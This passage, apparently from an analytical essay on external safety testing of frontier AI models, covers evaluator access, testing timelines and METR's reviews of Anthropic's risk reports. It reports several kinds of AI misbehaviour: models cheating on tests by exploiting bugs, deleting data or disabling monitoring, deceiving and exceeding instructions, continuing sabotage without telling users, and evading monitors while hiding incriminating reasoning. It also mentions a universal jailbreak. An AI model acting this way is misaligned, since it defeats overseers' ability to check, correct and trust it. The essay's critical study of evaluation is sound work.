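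Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood that this review would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions at the teams' request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Many people learn of such results only from the system card, a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. According to a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI makes the final decision on which evaluators' results go into its system cards.

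No external evaluator can stop a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can overrule it, much as Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends ending the leaders' power to do this. The index also found it unclear whether any group at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Under Anthropic's policy when it released Claude Opus 4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an internal safety official, made the final decision together.

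At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release.

Competition makes it harder for developers to commit in advance to safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework sets levels of measured capability at which the company has said it will add protections. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Mortgage buyers faced a similar problem because a bank that rejected bad loans could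 lose the whole pool to a competitor.

### How long evaluators get

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to gather the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed, and then spot-checked the results. Recent examples include:

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | At most 7 days |
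| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for such models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and only GPT-5's testing time came close. Developers often don't disclose testing times, so these examples may not be typical. In the late 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's longest testing period was between three and five weeks and xAI's was more than five weeks, although neither company named its evaluators.

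Some testers told Axios that they now get days to test a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. These limits matter most for detecting rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, a tester who can do only 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5%.

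Developers could give evaluators access earlier, which would leave time to fix any problems they find, but the model would be unfinished and the results might not apply to the version the public gets. If evaluators test a nearly final model instead, the developer may have to choose between releasing it with its faults and missing the launch date.

### Fixes that outsiders did not check

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved during training. It found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card that Apollo had advised against releasing that snapshot, even inside the company.

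Anthropic did not dispute Apollo's finding, and its own researchers had seen similar behavior. They thought the deception came largely from the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and they trained the model further to correct this before releasing it on May 22. The company's actions matched Apollo's advice but may not have resulted from it, since Anthropic already knew about the problem. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the final version behaved about as well as other released models. It did not repeat Apollo's tests on that version, so nobody knows whether Apollo would have withdrawn its objection.

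The same problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours testing the model's protections against misuse for hacking and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

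OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, and a second test could have shown whether it had. The institute had found the first jailbreak in six hours, so a test of similar length would have delayed the release very little.

### GPT-5.6, released with its faults disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, 2026, and to the public on July 9. METR had tried to measure the time horizon of the most capable version, Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

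| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The trend is a kind of outside view, and it was sensible to fall back on it. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, so METR's judgment depended partly on evidence from the developer, just as the risk studies NASA commissioned had depended on the opinions of NASA's experts.

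OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledged that METR could not measure the model reliably. Its summary called the cheating rate "unusually high" but did not mention that it was the highest METR had recorded, or give any of the three estimates. OpenAI suggested, perhaps correctly, that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training that made the model more persistent, though the model would still have been breaking rules.

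OpenAI found a related problem in its own tests, which simulated how Sol would have handled real coding tasks from the company's employees. In about 0.25% of tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system. The rate was higher than GPT-5.5's, though OpenAI described it as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 0.25% is one task in 400. If 100 programmers each gave Sol 20 tasks a day, they would see about five such incidents daily.

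The other evaluators' results were more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research without prompting. When researchers placed it in situations where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage but did not tell the user. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than from earlier models.

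OpenAI released Sol and advised people who use it for programming to supervise it, especially on long tasks. Unlike the banks that sold mortgage securities, OpenAI told the public about the defects. However, disclosure protects only people who understand it and can act on it. Transformer objected that beginners probably would not notice a serious error in time, and that people buy such models partly to avoid having to supervise them.

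OpenAI was more cautious about biology. GPT-5.6 exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, but OpenAI treated the model as high-risk and added safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several developers had done the same in 2025, when tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

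Cost may partly explain the difference. A developer can block dangerous biology questions and leave the rest of the product almost unchanged, but correcting a model that oversteps its instructions requires more training. Like Japan Atomic Power's embankment and watertight doors, the biology safeguards were a precaution the company could afford before experts agreed about the danger.

### GPT-4o and the testers who had no number

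On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Numerical evidence had favored the update, but experienced people had warned about it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI explained in a May 2 statement that the update had done well in standard tests and that people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so the testers could not support their impression with a number, much as Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the shuttle's seals. The company released the update because of the favorable results and later called that the wrong decision.

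The trial was badly suited to catching this fault. People often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model may score better when a company measures how much users like it. OpenAI had also begun training on ratings from ChatGPT users, which it thought might have contributed to the problem. The testers' impression was useful because it did not depend on user approval.

OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had objected or how strongly. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, so this case alone does not show that such doubts should always stop a release. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

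### Delaying one model and canceling another

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of concerns about the model's hacking ability, but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development for that reason. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety tests.

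That incident showed that a model can cause harm before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that public release is no longer the most important barrier, since a badly behaved model could do damage during training or testing. Yet external evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI's staff had begun using it widely, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It was the company's first model to reach the highest threshold for hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stronger isolation, monitoring of everything the model does with tools, and new behavioral tests that could block even internal use. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied. Unlike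 TEPCO's referral of the tsunami estimate, this delay led to protections before OpenAI went ahead.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting what it had done.

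These faults affected the model's main selling point. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A model that does more on its own and reports its actions less honestly is also harder to supervise, so the advice OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 users would have been a weak safeguard.

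OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes drop a planned product because of a bad test result. It is weaker evidence about how developers treat warnings from outsiders, because the result came from OpenAI's own tests. The company also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models that month. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. It has not made clear how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether it would have canceled the model if a rival had been about to overtake it.

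### Findings with no public response

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6's safeguards after the limited release in June and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. GPT-5.6 answered 99% of harmless prompts correctly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes no response from OpenAI to the refusal rate. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards before the public release two weeks later, or considered them adequate in combination with other protections, such as banning accounts.

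Several developers have had no outside test results to respond to. In its late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of external safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta has since let Apollo test a newer model, Muse Spark. xAI reported using evaluators but did not name them, and the institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. An adverse result at xAI would therefore not automatically require anyone to act or to explain why they had not.

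The known cases are probably a biased sample. Disaster inquiries mostly uncover warnings that people ignored, whereas system cards contain findings that developers agreed to publish, often with a fix. If a developer ignored a finding that depended on confidential information, a nondisclosure agreement could keep the evaluator from saying so. The examples show which responses are possible but not how common each is.

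### When a model recognizes a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes both adverse and favorable results harder to interpret. Evaluators usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting how often the model mentions a test.

An evaluator may distrust a good result because the model might behave well only when it thinks it is being watched, while a developer may distrust a bad one because the model might have treated the test as a harmless exercise. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities in the GPT-5.6 system card.

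Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios, the model recognizes 400 of them as tests, and it misbehaves in 10. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, all 10 cases came from the other 600 scenarios, and the rate in real use could be about 1.7%. If it misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is fake, the rate in real use could be zero. The possible range grows as recognition becomes more common:

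| Scenarios recognized as tests | Observed misbehavior | Possible rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 1% | 0% to 1.1% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 1% | 0% to 1.7% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 1% | 0% to 20% |

With 950 scenarios recognized, it is reasonable for the evaluator to fear a rate of 20% and for the developer to hope for zero. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

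The number of tests that models recognize is uncertain. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested for alignment (whether it follows its developers' intentions) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized just as many but mentioned them less often. It also completely misunderstood the purpose of one of Apollo's assessments in about 70% of samples.

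When a model says that it is being tested, evaluators can be left unable to reach a verdict. In February 2026 Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had often remarked in early tests that it was being tested, so Apollo expected to learn little without new experiments, which would have taken significant time. Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo first received a version of it. The lack of a formal finding was neither a warning nor a clearance, though a hurried reader could easily have mistaken it for a clearance.

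OpenAI runs simulations that reuse real conversations and coding tasks. In these simulations, GPT-5.6 very rarely reasoned about being graded or monitored. They give a better idea of ordinary behavior than less realistic tests, but they may miss situations that have not yet arisen, including some of the most dangerous ones.

In June 2026 METR argued that GPT-5.6's obvious cheating was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehavior. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade the company's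 monitors when researchers instructed it to.

OpenAI concluded from a wider set of tests that Astra was better behaved, and this may be right. But the number of flags would also fall if the model had become better at hiding its faults. METR had written in June that evaluators cannot rule this out with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

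## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

METR gained some of this deeper access at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied internal records and interviewed researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for this speedup at a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. In August the company said publicly that it had not reached the threshold. On November 5 METR wrote that the company plausibly had, and on November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met.

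Anthropic and METR worked from the same data and nearly agreed on the number, whereas NASA's managers and their critics had disagreed about the shuttle's risk by a factor of about a thousand. Anthropic and METR differed mainly over how to describe the number to people who could not see the data.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the dangers the company watches for and what it plans to do about them. One danger is that AI takes over so much of AI research that people can no longer understand or control the process. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for this danger. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that.

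The second is that Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. It compares the new pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more computers would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

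Doubling progress is different from doubling each researcher's output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This was Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues dispute it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

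Both figures could be right even if progress has not doubled. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, including six months of training runs that AI cannot shorten. If AI makes the rest of the work 12 times as fast, the total falls to 6.5 months, and progress is only 1.85 times as fast.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version loosened this by separating Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", a position it repeated to investors in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators, who are outsiders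 working inside the company, but makes any slowdown depend on its rivals.

### The February staff survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6.

METR found the evidence for the argument inadequate. The survey had too few participants and response options, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

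The miscount probably mattered less than the size of the survey. If 20 employees all said that a model could not do a researcher's job, as many as 14% of all employees might still say that it could, at the usual 95% confidence level. With one of the 20 answers left blank, that limit would be 15%. The blank would matter more if the person had skipped the question because their answer was "maybe".

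METR also noticed that Anthropic had considered whether AI could automate research completely, but not whether AI might speed up research dangerously long before that. By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, a change listed in the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026). It is not clear whether METR's criticism contributed.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

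METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the planned changes. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic supplied a revised version during that review too, and METR expected the public report to be changed to match. Anthropic was therefore willing to change its documents during a review, though not always enough to satisfy the reviewer.

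### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, although its models had scored near the maximum on its best tests of research tasks. The tests could therefore no longer measure how much the models were improving, so Anthropic had to rely more on other evidence about the pace of its work.

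In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR later read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used the private report's figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work brings as much progress as 23.6 months did before. That is about 11 days short of a doubling, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Readers of the public report could not tell whether "less than two" meant 1.97 or 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

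Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. It believed the estimate was probably too high, and it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15, the last date the report covered.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they had plausibly crossed an "early warning threshold". A company that waits until it has probably crossed such a threshold loses some of the warning. Anthropic's private view that it had plausibly passed a factor of two would have been more useful to readers, but the company left it out of the public version.

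The review might not have happened under the company's own procedures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the research section as part of its larger study of the company.

### How METR measured the pace

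The larger study took METR eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

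The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
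| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions used to build the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed. If most tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model may suddenly solve many of them, whereas the same rise in the test result takes a much larger improvement if their difficulty varies widely. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the index's uncertainty better than the confidence interval does.

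METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does.

Adding Anthropic's newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one jump, with the first Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace. Someone who had seen only the public models could reasonably have argued for that view and for a smaller estimate.

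METR also based its overall judgment partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

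These qualifications did not always reach the public. The summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gave the doubling without the range. Lorica (2026) gave the range in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still thought the central finding significant, but cautioned that it may not extend to more complicated work.

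METR does not seem to have set out to confirm an alarming belief. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Why people could read the estimate differently

An estimate of 1.9 is close enough to 2 that one could reasonably place Anthropic on either side of the threshold. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on how much certainty one needs, and people who want an early warning need less than people who want a measurement.

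The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 19 points a year since, which gives METR's ratio of 1.9. Anthropic's policy also refers to the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If the company had once sustained 12 points a year without that help, the new pace would be only 1.6 times as fast. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

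A similar problem arises if the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra nine points, that pace would be 11.8 points a year, and the actual 19 points is again about 1.6 times as much. Under either comparison, a doubling would require about 24 points a year. The scores are invented, but they show how an insider could accept METR's estimate and still deny that the company had met the threshold.

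An outsider could answer that the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears on the policy's last condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

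People disagreed within each organization as well as between the two. METR's team was not unanimous about the pace, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of one passage:

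| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past it had noticed an acceleration only afterward |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in a November 9 document about Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

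It is reasonable to consider expectations as well as benchmark scores, because scores show a faster pace of progress only after the research that produced it is finished. British officials faced a similar delay in 2020, when they had to act well before hospitals looked full. A developer that waited for its scores to prove that the pace had doubled could be several models too late to prepare.

But a declaration based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them.

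METR's work may have prompted the declaration, but nobody has shown that it did. The November 2 amendment came three days before METR published its findings, though Anthropic had presumably read the reports by then, since it had the right to redact them first. But Anthropic had known since August that it was close to the threshold, and it had newer data of its own. Companies that sell shares can also face lawsuits for leaving out an important risk, which gives them a reason to disclose even a doubtful one.

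Anthropic also did not concede METR's point that the company might have crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic based its declaration on models it had not yet built or released.

Anthropic had incentives both to disclose the figure and to withhold it. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Shareholders could see a doubled pace as a sign that the plan is working, but it is also the warning that the people who run the safety policy were supposed to watch for. The mortgage banks of 2006 kept Clayton's failure rates from investors because the figures could only lower the price investors would pay. Anthropic's figure could plausibly raise the price of its shares as well as alarm people, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finding that was only bad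 for business.

### What the declaration changed

Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page for its policy. The company told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish more.

The policy does contain plans for this situation. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It plans to do ambitious security research and check more systematically whether its models behave as their developers intend. It also aims to find more ways around its own safeguards than all the participants combined in its bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report such flaws. It would report its progress in future risk reports, subject to external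 review.

These steps are a reasonable response to the danger that people will lose track of what AI systems are doing inside the company, and none of them requires it to stop training or releasing models. Keeping complete records would help even if the true acceleration were 1.6 rather than 2. Because the precautions are less disruptive than a pause, a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold could have justified starting them in August.

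It is harder to judge whether they would be enough. If AI keeps speeding up the research, there will be less time to read the records and fix the problems found in them. Anthropic's stricter recommendations for the industry are meant for that situation, but the company has not promised to follow them unilaterally.

### Who controls the evidence

METR's agreements with Anthropic varied from one piece of work to the next. For its test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, for example, METR (2026) let Anthropic edit the summary. The terms of its work in the autumn of 2026 were:

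| Work | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Limited access to the model and information from Anthropic | Review and edit it, subject to METR's final approval |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of research acceleration, November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |

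In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. They guessed that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

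Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but let METR publish it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and during the company's review METR changed only minor wording and some details of method, not its conclusions. However, if Anthropic had vetoed another review, readers might never have heard of it.

In November Anthropic had a narrower right, to remove material from the review, and used it heavily. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It added a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

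Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details might help competitors speed up their own work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern about competitors is partly a safety argument, because if a document explains how Anthropic doubled its pace, publishing it might help rivals do the same and spread the danger. But any company would like to believe that keeping its trade secrets is also safer, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions the argument justifies.

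METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Brinsa notes that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published figures do. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to read it.

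In both autumn reviews, though, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Anthropic's private estimate was close to two, while the public report gave only "not yet". After seeing examples withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they give outsiders some reason to assume that the full version of a redacted risk report is more worrying.

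In October Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators access more like an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had already begun their review and worked without such access, but they expected different terms in future. Even in the acceleration study, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, though it got more information than it had expected.

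Better access would help evaluators catch more errors like the miscounted survey answer, but readers still couldn't check the evaluators' work. Someone with legal authority could check it without publishing the secrets. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks lawmakers should ask for METR's full report.

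## Arrangements under which organizations have acted on outside findings

METR could tell Anthropic what it had found but could not make the company act on it. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s and an experiment with pollution auditors in India both used arrangements that made outside numbers harder to dismiss.

### Drugs that doctors already trusted

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die as other heart attack patients. In the 1980s doctors often gave them encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress the extra beats very effectively. US regulators had approved both drugs for irregular heartbeats. DeMets and Friedman write in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that doctors widely believed the drugs should save lives, although earlier trials had not shown fewer deaths.

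Doctors could not have corrected this belief from experience. They could see on a heart monitor that the extra beats had stopped, but they had no untreated patients for comparison. In the trial that tested the two drugs, 7.7% of patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.5 deaths with the drugs and 0.6 without them, a difference too small to notice. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an account by the philosopher Holman, who also blames the drug industry's financial interests for distorting the evidence.

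The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient until one drug suppressed at least 80% of the extra heartbeats. A random half of these patients then received the drug that had worked, and the other half received a placebo. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold a drug that had just worked, which made recruitment harder, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides.

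The investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. They weren't trying to prove harm, and they reasoned that nobody would let the trial run long enough to prove it. But an independent monitoring board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patients enrolled. The board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had proposed, and for a matching boundary for harm.

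### How a stopping boundary works

A monitoring board checks the results several times during a trial, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the researchers announce that it works as soon as a result passes the usual 5% test. They will be wrong 5% of the time if they check once, but 14% of the time if they check five evenly spaced times. A stopping boundary keeps the overall rate of false alarms down by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

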